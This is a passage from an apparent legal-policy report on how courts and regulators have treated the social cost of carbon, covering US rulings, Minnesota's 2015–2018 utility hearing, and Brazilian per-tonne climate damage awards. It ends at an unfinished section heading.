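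The Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management had agreed to let Arch Coal expand its West Elk mine. Their draft study priced the mine's methane emissions at $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, for a total of $6.9 million. An economist at the bureau warned in an email that such prices were controversial, since estimates ran from $5 to more than $800 a tonne. The mine's emissions could therefore cost from $6 million to $984 million a year. The agencies removed the cost from the final study and wrote that nobody could predict the climate effects of a single source. They kept their estimate of the economic benefits, which was more than $1 billion.

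The judge found the explanation false, because a method existed and the agencies had used it in their own draft. They had prepared "half of a cost-benefit analysis" and relied on that half to approve the project. Leaving out the cost in effect set it at zero, a value nobody in the record had suggested. He added that the agencies might have been able to justify ignoring the SCC or giving it little weight if they had stated their reasons in the study.

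At $21 a tonne, the missing cost would have been $6.9 million, less than 1 per cent of the claimed benefits, so including it would have made little difference to the arithmetic. That figure covered only the methane from the mine, not the carbon dioxide from burning the coal. The ruling protects the public's right to an honest account of a project's effects, and a good explanation would have met its requirements as well as a price would.

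### The pipeline cases

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit has been more willing to accept such an explanation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines and gas export terminals, has repeatedly declined to rely on the SCC in environmental studies under NEPA. In *EarthReports v. FERC* (2016), a challenge to an export terminal in Maryland, the court accepted FERC's three reasons: economists did not agree on a discount rate, the SCC did not measure a project's physical effects on the environment, and there was no accepted dollar threshold for significant climate damage.

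The last reason is the most persuasive for a study under NEPA, because an agency has to judge whether an effect is significant and cannot do so from a figure of $50 million without something to compare it with. The disagreement over discount rates is a weaker reason. It would rule out almost any valuation of long-term harm, and FERC could have shown the result at several rates.

In *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2017), which concerned pipelines carrying gas to power stations in Florida, the D.C. Circuit told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to estimate the emissions from burning the gas or explain why it could not. FERC also had to say whether it still held to its earlier reasons for rejecting the social cost of carbon (SCC). In *Vecinos para el Bienestar de la Comunidad Costera v. FERC* (2021), about export terminals in Texas, the court again required a better explanation because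 FERC had not addressed a regulation that required agencies to evaluate uncertain effects by generally accepted scientific methods. (The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew that regulation in 2025.) The court did not order FERC to use the SCC in either case, and in 2023 it accepted FERC's refusal to use it for a gas export project in Alaska.

These rulings can be reconciled with the Colorado decision. FERC gave reasons that the judges could assess, whereas the Forest Service deleted a cost it had already calculated and then said it could not be calculated.

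### Whether an agency may count harm to the whole world

The Department of Energy used the working group's global figures when it set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators in 2014. Manufacturers challenged the standards, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld them in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy* (2016).

The manufacturers argued first that the department had no authority to consider climate damage. The governing statute required it to consider "the need for national energy … conservation", which the department had taken to include the environmental benefits of using less energy. The judges had no doubt that Congress had intended the department to have that authority.

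The manufacturers' second argument was that the SCC itself was too flawed to use. They relied on a US Chamber of Commerce letter complaining that the public did not know exactly who had worked on the estimate, that nobody had peer-reviewed the inputs to the models, and that the damage functions were arbitrary. The department had acknowledged that the estimates had limits and cited supporting letters, the working group's 2010 report and federal guidance on peer review, but it had not answered the complaints one by one. The judges thought this general response was enough.

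The judges explained that they would send a decision back over an imperfect model only if the model bore "no rational relationship" to reality, or if the agency failed to defend it when challenged. A commentator on JD Supra suspected that most scientists would consider this standard generous. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*, the court concluded that the department had "acted in a manner worthy of our deference".

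The manufacturers also complained that the department had compared 30 years of costs with hundreds of years of climate benefits. The department replied that it had compared each year's cost of cutting emissions with the value of the emissions cut that year. The judges accepted this, and the department was right. A tonne of carbon dioxide keeps doing harm long after the spending that would have prevented it, and discounting already accounts for the delay.

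Finally, the manufacturers objected to comparing worldwide benefits with national costs under a statute about national energy conservation. The department answered that carbon dioxide released in the United States affects the climate everywhere. The judges found the comparison reasonable and noted that the manufacturers had not identified any global costs the department should have included. The ruling allows an agency to count global harm but does not require it to, and leaves open whether an agency could defend a purely domestic figure.

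### Whether an agency may count only domestic harm

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, considered that issue in *State of California et al v. Zinke et al* (2020), usually known as *California v. Bernhardt*. In 2016 the Bureau of Land Management had limited the venting, burning and leaking of natural gas from wells on federal and tribal land. Natural gas is mostly methane, and the working group had published a separate social cost of methane, calculated in the same way as the SCC. The bureau valued the methane reductions at $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion over ten years, and estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $740 million to $1 billion.

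In 2018, under President Trump, the bureau repealed most of the rule. It counted only damage within the United States, which cut the value of the same methane reductions to between $66 million and $259 million. The repeal therefore appeared to have a net benefit of $720 million to $1.08 billion. It would have shown a net loss of very roughly $500 million to $1.3 billion at the 2016 value for methane. The bureau attributed the difference between its two analyses largely to the change from global to domestic damage.

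The bureau argued that Trump's 2017 executive order had withdrawn the working group's figures and that agencies should focus on Americans under the 2003 White House circular. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the president "did not alter by fiat what constitutes the best available science". She also found that neither document prohibited agencies from considering global damage. The order mentioned domestic and international effects, and the circular let agencies choose whether to report effects abroad.

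She also found that the domestic figure was a poor estimate even of domestic harm. The bureau had produced it within months and without public comment or peer review. The figure left out harm to American citizens, troops and companies abroad, and the effects of foreign damage on trade, migration and security. The bureau admitted that the figure might understate the American share. The National Academies had reported in 2017 that existing models could not credibly produce a domestic figure, because they left out effects that spread from one country to another. Even Pindyck, the economist most critical of the climate models, had told the bureau that its domestic-only approach was economically wrong and that it should use the full international value.

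Courts usually defer to an agency's technical judgement, but Gonzalez Rogers saw little reason to do so here. The bureau had conceded that valuing methane damage was outside its expertise. It had also promised a better estimate but, almost two years later, had not shown that it had started work on one.

Part of her reasoning is open to doubt. Writing on the website of the American College of Environmental Lawyers, a lawyer critical of the Trump administration could still imagine conservative judges treating the choice between global and domestic harm as a matter of policy, not science. That seems right for losses that fall only on foreigners, but whether damage abroad also costs Americans money is a factual question. The finding that the bureau had botched its domestic estimate is therefore more secure than the suggestion that economists had ruled out a domestic focus altogether.

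*Trump slashed the social cost of carbon. A judge noticed*, an E&E News article, reports that some legal experts said much would depend on whether other courts agreed. In October 2020 a federal judge in Wyoming took a different view and struck down most of the original 2016 rule, partly because the bureau had failed to consider the rule's domestic costs and benefits separately from the global ones. The bureau had already lost in another court for counting only domestic damage. An agency can reduce the risk of losing on either ground by publishing both domestic and global figures and explaining which one it relies on.

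### Challenges to the figure itself

In 2021 two groups of states sued to stop every agency from using the working group's restored figures, without waiting to challenge a particular rule. Missouri and 12 other states filed in one federal court, and Louisiana and nine others in another. They argued that President Biden had no authority to impose the figures and that the group should have invited public comment before publishing them. The Louisiana group also argued that several statutes allowed agencies to consider only domestic effects.

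Before a federal court can decide arguments like these, the plaintiff must have standing. It must show that it has suffered or imminently will suffer a concrete injury, that the challenged conduct is the cause, and that a ruling in its favour would probably prevent or remedy the injury.

The Missouri group lost on this point at every stage. The trial court dismissed the suit in August 2021, and the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed in October 2022, according to Climate Case Chart's *Missouri v. Biden*. The states had predicted higher prices and lower tax revenue, but the appeals court found that any such losses would come from hypothetical future regulations, not from the figures. It also rejected the argument that the lack of a comment period was an injury in itself. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2023, according to the Climate Litigation Database's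 *Missouri v. Biden*.

Louisiana did better at first, winning an injunction from Judge James Cain on 11 February 2022. The injunction barred the administration from using the figures and required it to return to the earlier approach of counting domestic effects at higher discount rates. *Legal Challenges to President Biden's Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases Estimates*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, reports that the White House budget office identified at least 38 rules that agencies would have to delay.

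Cain thought the states already faced an injury because they help to carry out federal environmental programmes. His example was an ozone pollution rule in which EPA had used the new figures. But the Trump administration had proposed that rule using its own, much lower figures, and the Biden administration adopted it without significant changes. This suggests that the price of carbon made little difference to what the states had to do.

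The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit suspended the injunction on 16 March, 33 days after Cain issued it. In May the Supreme Court refused to reinstate it, and no justice noted a dissent. Otum, Pujari and Kelsh (2022), in *Despite Carbon Cost Win, Biden Climate Plans Still at Risk*, thought the Court probably refused because allowing a challenge before any agency had relied on the figures would have upended basic principles of administrative law. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the case in April 2023. Noe (2023), in *States' Challenge to Use of "Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases"*, quotes the circuit court's finding that the states' claims relied on "a chain of hypotheticals", because agencies might or might not use the figures in a way that burdened the states.

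The law firm Pillsbury explained that, in practice, opponents have to wait until an agency uses the figure in a decision that affects them. This rule is sensible because the same price can determine whether one regulation is justified and be irrelevant to another. The drawback is that if a regulation's other benefits are large enough to justify it, a court may never need to decide whether the carbon price was sound, so a doubtful figure could remain in use for years. A company ordered to pay damages at an official price would not face this obstacle, because the order would be a concrete injury.

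### What the courts have left undecided

No judge in these cases found that any dollar value was correct. The Ninth Circuit required a price above zero, and the Seventh Circuit accepted the working group's figures because the Department of Energy had defended them adequately. Gonzalez Rogers gave the working group the strongest support, calling its work the best available science, but she was comparing it with a hurried alternative and did not decide what a tonne of methane costs. Cain came closest to imposing a particular method, and his order lasted less than five weeks.

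A plaintiff seeking damages could get only limited help from these rulings. In *Zero Zone*, the department could answer the Chamber of Commerce's three complaints in general terms because it had to show only that its decision was reasonable. In a damages trial, the defendant's lawyers could cross-examine the plaintiff's expert on the same complaints. The expert would have to explain who chose the inputs and why the damage function was reliable, and the jury could reject the figure if the answers were weak.

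The courts also said little about extreme outcomes. The dispute in 2008 was over whether to include any value, and the main dispute in California was over geography. The manufacturers in *Zero Zone* challenged the damage functions, but the judges did not examine how those functions accounted for catastrophe. None of these courts decided whether the working group's 95th-percentile value was a sound measure of tail risk, or how an agency should combine it with the average.

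### Whether refusing to price carbon means pricing it at zero

In memo M-25-27, the Trump administration set out its 2025 policy of not putting a dollar value on emissions. It revived the argument NHTSA had lost in court in 2008, that the value was too uncertain to include.

Leaving emissions out of the dollar totals amounts to pricing them at zero only if the agency decides on those totals alone. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, saves $80 million worth of fuel and prevents a million tonnes of emissions. An agency that adopts only rules whose dollar benefits exceed their costs will reject it, just as it would if it had priced the emissions at zero. But officials could instead consider the emissions alongside the dollar totals and ask whether preventing a million tonnes is worth the remaining $20 million. Adopting the rule would imply that they value the emissions at $20 a tonne or more,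 while rejecting it would imply a value below $20, though not necessarily zero.

NHTSA had set its standard by maximising net benefits in dollars, so the Ninth Circuit was right to treat its omission of climate damage as a value of zero. An agency that described the damage in words and seriously weighed it would have a better defence. Executive Order 12866 recognises that some benefits are hard to quantify and tells agencies to consider them anyway. The Bureau of Land Management relied on this in California to defend its failure to price the health effects of its repeal. The argument failed in *Bernhardt* because Gonzalez Rogers found that the bureau had acknowledged harm to health without trying to evaluate it or weigh it against the savings.

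Opponents of the 2025 policy have much more evidence than NHTSA's challengers, who had no common federal figure to cite. Agencies also still put dollar values on other uncertain effects, as EPA did with future fuel costs when it repealed its vehicle standards in 2026. Leaving out the cost of carbon could change the outcome of the analysis, as it could have for NHTSA, because a high enough carbon price would turn even EPA's most favourable result for the repeal into a net loss. A Supreme Court precedent that Gonzalez Rogers applied to the bureau also requires an agency to give a detailed justification when it contradicts its own earlier factual findings.

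The government has several answers. The 2008 ruling binds only the courts within the Ninth Circuit, and challenges to national rules under the Clean Air Act go to the D.C. Circuit, which has accepted FERC's reasons for not using the SCC. (Those cases concerned environmental studies, so they do not settle what an agency must include in a cost-benefit analysis.) NHTSA never explained why it thought the range of estimates was too wide, whereas the 2025 memo lists eight sources of uncertainty. The range is also much wider now. The published estimates that Moore and colleagues later collected vary far more than the values proposed in comments on NHTSA's rule in 2005 and 2006, most of which were within a few tens of dollars of one another.

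The government could also cite *Citizens for Clean Air v. EPA* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed EPA to disregard recycling as a way to reduce pollution from a waste incinerator. The challengers had no hard evidence that recycling would reduce emissions from a plant that already had modern controls. When NHTSA relied on this case, the judges distinguished it because the evidence for a carbon price was substantial and the statute in the earlier case had set a higher standard. The comparison is probably weaker today because the evidence has grown.

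EPA's best answer may be to avoid relying on a cost-benefit analysis. It based the 2026 repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act, and if a court agrees that the act gives EPA no power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, the value of the emissions becomes irrelevant. NHTSA's lawyers similarly argued that the fuel economy statute did not require the agency to consider carbon dioxide. The judges rejected this partly because NHTSA had not given that reason in the rule itself, whereas EPA gave its legal reason in the repeal.

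The opponents have the better argument whenever an agency justifies a decision by comparing dollar totals. Wide uncertainty is a good reason to publish several prices, as the working group did, but it does not show that leaving prices out makes the comparison more accurate. If a statute does not call for a cost-benefit analysis, the government could reasonably win by explaining why it gave climate damage little weight.

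### What Loper Bright and Seven County change

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect these arguments, although neither concerned the SCC. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

This matters most for geographic scope. If a statute is unclear about whether an agency may count harm to other countries, the agency's view no longer controls. The states in the Louisiana case argued that the Clean Air Act protects only "the Nation's air resources", and a court deciding that question today would interpret the act without deferring to EPA. The change could hurt either side, because EPA's 2026 view that the act covers only local or regional pollution gets no deference either.

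The Ninth Circuit's 2008 ruling is more open to challenge after *Loper Bright* than the Seventh Circuit's. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Chevron* when it let NHTSA use cost-benefit analysis under a statute that did not mention it, while the Seventh Circuit seems to have reached its own view that Congress let the Department of Energy consider climate damage. The Supreme Court also said in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions based on *Chevron* remain precedents, so neither ruling has automatically lost its force.

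Judges still apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to an agency's findings of fact and choices of policy. An agency that selects a discount rate or a damage function can therefore expect about as much deference as before, provided the statute lets it consider the harm. Pillsbury suggested in 2023 that courts might be sceptical of rules whose benefits depended on a higher SCC. It cited *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), but in that case the Supreme Court rejected a power plant rule because EPA had not considered its cost. As Gonzalez Rogers noted, the justices left open whether an agency may rely on a rule's side benefits.

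*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) has a more direct effect on mines and pipelines. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the federal railway regulator for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining the line might bring. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to give agencies substantial deference over the scope of NEPA studies, and held that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects.

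FERC can now more easily decline to study the emissions from burning a pipeline's gas. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit had told it to estimate those emissions or explain why it could not. Without an estimate in tonnes, FERC cannot apply the social cost of carbon. Cases like *High Country* are also harder to win. The Forest Service's false explanation might still count as an error, but the Supreme Court said that a flawed study does not necessarily justify overturning an approval unless the agency might have decided differently with a better one. A judge who compared $6.9 million of methane damage with more than $1 billion of claimed benefits could well leave the mine's approval in place.

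*Seven County* has much less bearing on the Ninth Circuit's order that NHTSA price carbon, because the court based that order on the agency's own cost-benefit analysis, not on NEPA. A plaintiff who wants a court to require a carbon price now has a better chance challenging a regulation that an agency has justified in dollars than challenging a permit for a single project.

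## The Minnesota hearing that tested the figure on evidence

LauraSue Schlatter, an administrative law judge in Minnesota, had to assess the SCC itself, whereas federal judges asked whether agencies had explained their use of it. She hears evidence for state agencies and recommends a decision. Nineteen expert witnesses testified about the price of carbon dioxide, most of them in person at a hearing in September 2015, and anyone who proposed a price had to support it by a preponderance of the evidence. Bailey and Bookbinder (2016), who were critical of the figure, thought in *The Social Cost of Carbon on Trial* that the case might be the closest the country would get to an in-depth public debate about using the SCC in policy.

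### The 1993 law and the first round

In 1993 the Minnesota legislature told the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity companies, to "quantify and establish a range of environmental costs" for each method of generating electricity, as far as practicable. Utilities must use the range when they compare ways of meeting future demand. Suppose a proposed gas plant would emit a million tons of carbon dioxide a year. At $40 a ton, the comparison adds $40 million a year to the plant's cost, which might make a wind farm look cheaper. The utility does not have to pay the $40 million if it builds the gas plant anyway.

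The commission set its first permanent values after another judge, Allan Klein, heard testimony from about 50 witnesses over 27 days. In January 1997 it priced carbon dioxide at $0.30 to $3.10 a ton. It relied mainly on an IPCC report and one expert's testimony, and it allowed for uncertainty by choosing a lower estimate of global damage and a higher discount rate.

Fuel suppliers and utilities appealed, arguing that the evidence was speculative. In *In the Matter of the Quantification of Environmental Costs* (1998), the Minnesota Court of Appeals agreed that the expert had relied on some assumptions and speculation, but it upheld the range. The court asked only whether the commission had substantial evidence for its decision and had explained it adequately. It was also "disinclined to prohibit the state" from considering the environment in its planning. A company ordered to pay damages based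 on admittedly speculative testimony would have a much better ground for appeal.

For the next 20 years the commission did little more to the carbon price than adjust it for inflation. By 2017 the range was $0.44 to $4.64 a ton.

### The question and the parties

Environmental groups asked for an update in 2013. Two state agencies, the Department of Commerce and the Pollution Control Agency, recommended adopting the federal SCC at once. The commission thought that premature and sent the matter to Schlatter. She was to decide whether the federal figure was "reasonable and the best available measure" of the environmental cost of carbon dioxide and, if not, which measure the evidence better supported. The commission also told the parties to estimate the damage from emissions, not the cost of cutting them, which later ruled out several arguments.

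Schlatter put the burden of proof on anyone who proposed a value, including those who wanted to keep the 1997 range. The main parties proposed very different prices:

| Party | Expert witnesses | Proposed price for carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies | Michael Hanemann, an economist, and Kevin Gurney, who studies the carbon cycle | The federal figures |
| Environmental groups | Stephen Polasky, an economist, and three scientists | The federal figures, including the 95th-percentile value |
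| Peabody Energy, a coal company | Seven, including the physicist William Happer, the meteorologist Richard Lindzen and the economist Richard Tol | Zero or less |
| Three utilities and a group of large industrial customers | The economists Anne Smith and Ted Gayer | The 1997 range, or a new one of similar size |
| Xcel Energy, another utility | Nicholas Martin, its environmental policy manager | $12.13 to $41.40 a short ton |

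The range in Xcel Energy's *Reply Brief and Findings of Fact Regarding CO2* (2015) is for emissions in 2015. A short ton is 2,000 pounds, about 9 per cent less than a metric tonne. In their *Proposed Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Recommendations* (2015), the three utilities calculated a range of $1.42 to $5.14 a metric tonne for emissions in 2020.

Tol, who built FUND, testified only in writing for a company that wanted the federal figure rejected. The parties agreed that he and four other witnesses did not have to attend the hearing, so nobody cross-examined him there.

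Schlatter's April 2016 report for the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings, *In the Matter of the Further Investigation into Environmental and Socioeconomic Costs*, shows that the only evidence on carbon dioxide she excluded was one sentence about wildlife and a photograph of a thermometer hanging above a charcoal grill. She admitted the rest of the expert testimony and decided afterwards how much weight to give it. The industrial customers objected that William Rom, a physician testifying for a doctors' group, was not qualified to endorse the federal figure. Schlatter agreed that his testimony alone could not have justified the figure, but she gave his evidence on health considerable weight. He estimated that the figure omitted at least $930 billion of health damage in 2100.

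### Disputes that the evidence settled

Peabody's scientists argued that the climate was not changing significantly, or that people were not causing the change, and that more carbon dioxide would benefit the world. They put climate sensitivity at 1 or 1.5°C. Schlatter found that the IPCC's ranges, which ran up to 4.5°C, were more accurate because they drew on a large peer-reviewed literature and several independent kinds of evidence. Peabody's experts had impressive credentials, but she thought that literature was clearly more reliable than their own reading of the evidence.

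She was also persuaded that the federal figure was too low. The damage functions drew on fewer than 50 empirical studies, which were neither current nor comprehensive. The functions were especially weak on catastrophes and the distant future, and they left out many effects on health and the environment. These flaws did not rule out the figure, because nobody had offered a better estimate and she had to choose the best one available. In an ordinary lawsuit, findings like these could defeat the party relying on the figure, since a plaintiff seeking damages does not win just because the defendant's estimate is worse.

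The utilities and industrial customers wanted to price a ton as if nobody would emit carbon dioxide after it, or to average the prices of the first and last tons. Both methods lower the price, since each ton does more damage in a hotter world. Schlatter rejected the first method partly because it assumed that the world would soon have an effective programme for cutting emissions, and its supporters had produced no evidence of one. She thought the second method brought in the cost of cutting emissions, which the commission had ruled out.

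The evidence also went against a discount rate of 7 per cent. The state agencies could not find an economist who had used a rate above 5.5 per cent for climate damage, and Tol's own review of 39 studies had found only two above 5 per cent. Schlatter and the commission also said that a utility's cost of capital does not affect how much harm its emissions do.

Critics also attacked the working group's procedure. The federal figure had not been peer reviewed, and the working group had designed it to help agencies assess their own rules, whereas Minnesota would require private companies to use it. Schlatter accepted the distinction but thought the hearing had fixed the problem, because the companies had been able to challenge every part of the calculation. This is a useful precedent for bringing an official estimate into court, because it suggests that the estimate's official status matters less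 than whether the people it affects have had a fair chance to challenge it.

### Disputes that became choices of policy

Schlatter approved all three of the working group's discount rates, 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent. On the same record, the commissioners dropped the lowest because they thought it had weaker support. For a ton emitted in 2020, the federal average was $63.56 at 2.5 per cent and $43.06 at 3 per cent, so dropping the lowest rate cut the top of the range by about a third. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Order Updating Environmental Cost Values* (2018) acknowledges that the choice of rate "reflects a policy judgment". It also notes that 3 and 5 per cent matched the commission's 1997 decision, though consistency with that decision is not evidence about the right rate.

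Schlatter and the commission refused to derive the discount rate from the Ramsey formula. She objected that the formula treats society as a single person who lives forever, and that it would produce a rate that started high and fell over time. EPA's 2023 rate also falls over time but starts at about 2 per cent, so her second objection was really to the numbers that Peabody and the utilities would have put into the formula.

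Schlatter had the most difficulty with the time horizon. The working group took its projections of population, income and emissions from published scenarios that ended in 2100, then extrapolated them to 2300 without peer review. About half of the federal figure at a 3 per cent discount rate came from damage after 2100. She thought the best evidence supported ending the calculation in 2100, but she was certain that carbon dioxide would still be doing harm after that, so she recommended ending it in 2200. She admitted that the evidence for the years from 2100 to 2200 was no stronger than the evidence for the century after.

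None of the parties had asked for 2200, and both Xcel and the environmental groups warned that it would be burdensome to calculate. Someone would have had to obtain all three models, change their code and rerun them, then repeat the work at every update. The commission rejected 2200 and used 2100 for the low end of its range and 2300 for the high end. It reasoned that extrapolating was not clearly less reliable than assuming that damage falls to zero in 2101. This is the better solution for a body that can publish a range. In a damages case, a compromise like Schlatter's could produce an amount that no expert had calculated or defended.

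Evidence could not settle the geographic scope either. Carbon dioxide from a Minnesota power station mixes into the whole atmosphere, but that fact does not determine whose losses Minnesota should count. The industrial customers thought the answer should depend on who pays for the policy and who benefits. Because the law and the commission's instructions called for an estimate of the damage that the state's power stations cause, Schlatter counted that damage wherever it occurs. The commission had taken the same view in 1997.

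There was also a dispute over whether to err high or low when the evidence runs out. Klein had recommended low values in the first round because a price more than twice the true damage can do more harm than no price at all. If the true damage is $10 a ton, for example, a price of $25 is further from the truth than zero. The utilities and Peabody relied on this passage. But Klein had also written that paying too much is "just as bad" as paying too little, which supports using the best estimate rather than a low one. Schlatter urged the commission not to follow him and to be cautious about the planet rather than the money, quoting a proverb that people cannot eat money. Her approach is defensible in planning, but it is not a finding of fact, and a judge who adopted it in a damages case would be favouring the plaintiff.

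### What happened to the tail

The federal range for 2020 also included a 95th-percentile value of $126.10 a short ton, $83 above the average at the same discount rate. The environmental groups wanted Minnesota to adopt the 95th-percentile value. The state agencies defended it before Schlatter but took no position on it before the commission.

Hanemann, the agencies' economist, quoted a remark that nobody would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison is inexact because the models did not give a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Xcel erred in the other direction, arguing that the 95th-percentile value was by definition "95 percent likely of being too high". That would be true only if the models had captured every serious harm, and Schlatter found that they had not.

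She agreed with the agencies and environmental groups that the other federal values probably understated the damage and did not represent the risk of a tipping point well. She still rejected the 95th-percentile value because, although it was higher, it was "not supported by specific evidence or reasoning" showing that it measured the missing risk. She approved the federal figure as the best available, except for this value and the time horizon of 2300.

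Schlatter's reasoning is hard to fault. A high percentile shows how far a model's results spread when its inputs vary. If the model leaves out the collapse of an ice sheet, so does its 95th percentile, and the extra $83 a ton has no connection to what that collapse would cost. Supporters of the 95th-percentile value had proved that something was missing, but not how much. The result is still uncomfortable, because a risk that Schlatter believed was real added nothing to the price beyond what the averages already included.

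Schlatter did keep the severe outcomes in the estimate. Xcel had built its range by taking the 25th and 75th percentiles of the federal results at each discount rate and averaging them across the rates. It argued that extreme values were of little practical use, since the highest would justify closing every fossil fuel plant and the lowest would justify changing nothing. Schlatter replied that the severe outcomes were of great concern and that ignoring them would be unreasonable. The average of the federal results counts every run, including the worst, in proportion to its probability.

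Polasky's testimony for the environmental groups included one set of federal results in which the average was $43 a ton and the 75th percentile was $44, so nearly three-quarters of the runs fell below the average. Schlatter asked whether $43 was a reasonable estimate and the best available. Had she asked whether the damage was more likely than not to be at least $43, those results would have supported answering no. The answers to these two questions can differ far more when the harm is rare and enormous. In Weil's example of a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths, the expected number of deaths is 100, but the most likely number is zero. A plaintiff in an AI case would therefore need the court to accept expected harm as the thing to be proved before any expert testified about its size.

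Schlatter also found that the danger of a tipping point justified a high initial price until scientists knew more, and the commission cited this finding when it decided to count damage up to 2300. Tail risk therefore influenced the commission's assumptions, although the commission never priced it separately. The influence was limited, since the commission also dropped the 2.5 per cent discount rate and accepted Schlatter's recommendation to leave out the 95th-percentile value. Together these two decisions reduced the top of the range for 2020 from about $126 to about $43.

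### The commission's range and its replacement

The commission voted three to two on 27 July 2017 for a range of $9.05 to $43.06 per short ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. Stoel Rives, the law firm that represented the industrial customers, published the numbers the same day. The written order of January 2018 lowered the top to $42.46 after the utilities did the full calculation. The low end includes damage up to 2100, discounted at 5 per cent, and the high end includes damage up to 2300, discounted at 3 per cent. Stopping at 2100 reduced the federal value at 5 per cent by about a quarter, from $12.30.

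The two dissenters wanted the higher range that the state agencies had proposed, according to Utility Dive, which Alpha News reports as $12.30 to $63.56. Dan Lipschultz, who proposed the winning range, told the Star Tribune that it was a "dramatic and I think appropriate increase". The top of the winning range was about nine times the old value.

Utility Dive also noted that the new range was close to Xcel's. Schlatter had found no theoretical support for Xcel's practice of averaging across discount rates, and the commission declined to adopt it, but the commission's own choices led to almost the same prices. The commissioners quoted Xcel's argument that several of the choices have "no one correct answer", and a body with that much freedom can reach a moderate result through more than one defensible set of choices. The similarity does not prove that the commissioners worked backwards from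 a number they liked.

They had a firmer answer to the claim that the exercise was too uncertain, repeating what the commission had written in 2007: "The future is uncertain. The need to plan for the future is not." Utilities must still test their plans with no environmental cost as well, to show how much difference the carbon price makes.

Bailey and Bookbinder had expected a "near-certain appeal". *Minnesota PUC Requires SCC Use for Utilities* reports that the industrial customers asked the commission to reconsider in January 2018. No appeal court appears to have ruled on the new values, so the 1998 decision, which concerned a price of about $3 at most, seems to be the only appellate ruling on Minnesota's carbon price.

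The new range was still in use when the commission set a separate price for complying with future carbon regulations. Daily Energy Insider reports that price as $5 to $25 a ton from 2025, and the environmental cost for that year as $10.07 to $46.96.

In February 2023 the legislature overrode the commission's choices by requiring it to use EPA's new estimates, which were still in draft, with a central discount rate of 2 per cent, according to *Minnesota Law Requires Public Utilities Commission to Use EPA's Updated SC-GHG Values*. Minnesota was the first state to adopt them. EPA's central value of $190 a tonne for 2020 is about $172 a short ton, roughly four times the top of the range that the commission had reached after nearly four years of proceedings. The commission must switch to any figures higher than EPA's that the federal working group or a successor publishes, but the clause makes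 no similar provision for lower ones.

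## Courts that have used a price per tonne in damages cases

Judges in Brazil and Indonesia have ordered defendants to pay damages for each tonne of carbon emitted, usually in cases of illegal land clearing or burning. Minnesota's utilities, by contrast, use the carbon price to compare power stations and never have to pay it.

*From Chainsaws to Courtrooms* (Tigre and Cirne, 2026) cites a count by the Grantham Research Institute in London of 85 suits worldwide that seek money for harm to the climate. Of these, 36 try to hold companies responsible for their part in global emissions, and 32 of the 36 are American. The other 49 concern unlawful acts in a particular place, such as clearing a stretch of forest. Brazil has 39 of them, Indonesia nine and China one. All the per-tonne awards that Tigre and Cirne describe came from suits over local unlawful acts.

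### How Brazilian judges calculate the sum

In 2024 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which issues rules and guidelines for the courts, published a protocol for valuing the climate damage from deforestation and forest fires. The legal blog Eye on ESG sets out its six steps:

1. Measure the damaged area in hectares.
2. Estimate the average amount of carbon stored in each hectare.
3. Multiply the two figures to get the carbon lost.
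4. Convert the carbon into carbon dioxide by multiplying by about 3.67.
5. Choose a price per tonne of carbon dioxide.
6. Multiply the tonnes by the price.

A February 2026 judgment against Nilton Oliveira da Silva illustrates the steps. The case concerned forest in Antimary, a federal settlement in Amazonas state for communities that make their living from forest products. The area, emissions, price and award below come from JUMA's *Ministério Público Federal e INCRA vs. Nilton Oliveira da Silva*, an entry in a litigation database run by a research group in Rio de Janeiro. The two carbon figures are calculated backwards from those numbers.

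| Step | Figure in the da Silva case |
|---|---|
| Area cleared | 181.40 hectares |
| Carbon stored per hectare | About 161 tonnes |
| Carbon lost | About 29,300 tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide | 107,470.09 tonnes |
| Price | $5 a tonne |
| Award for climate damage | R$2,839,589.54, or about $537,000 |

Brazilian courts have often accepted satellite images as evidence of the area cleared, but the carbon per hectare is more open to dispute. The Amazon Fund, which collects donations to reduce deforestation, assumes 100 tonnes. A study of Amazonas state found an average of 161, and IPAM, the research institute whose carbon calculator the protocol uses, puts the figure for Amazon forest at about 179. For the same clearing at the same price, IPAM's figure produces an award nearly 80 per cent larger than the Amazon Fund's.

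The damages are based on the emissions themselves, so the plaintiff does not have to show which drought or flood they helped to cause. In another Antimary case, the 7ª Vara Federal Ambiental e Agrária da SJAM, a federal environmental court in Manaus, treated the illegal loss of stored carbon and the resulting emissions as the climate damage itself. Brazilian law imposes liability for environmental damage without proof of fault, and the duty to repair it passes to later holders of the land. The defendant never appeared, and a public defender argued for him that nobody had proved he cleared the forest, but the court held him responsible because he had registered the land as his own.

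Public agencies and prosecutors bring most of these cases, and the money generally goes to a public fund. An American city that sought damages based on the social cost of carbon would have to explain why it should be compensated for losses in other countries. A Brazilian prosecutor avoids that problem by suing for damage to the climate itself, which no single party owns.

### Why the minimum price is $5

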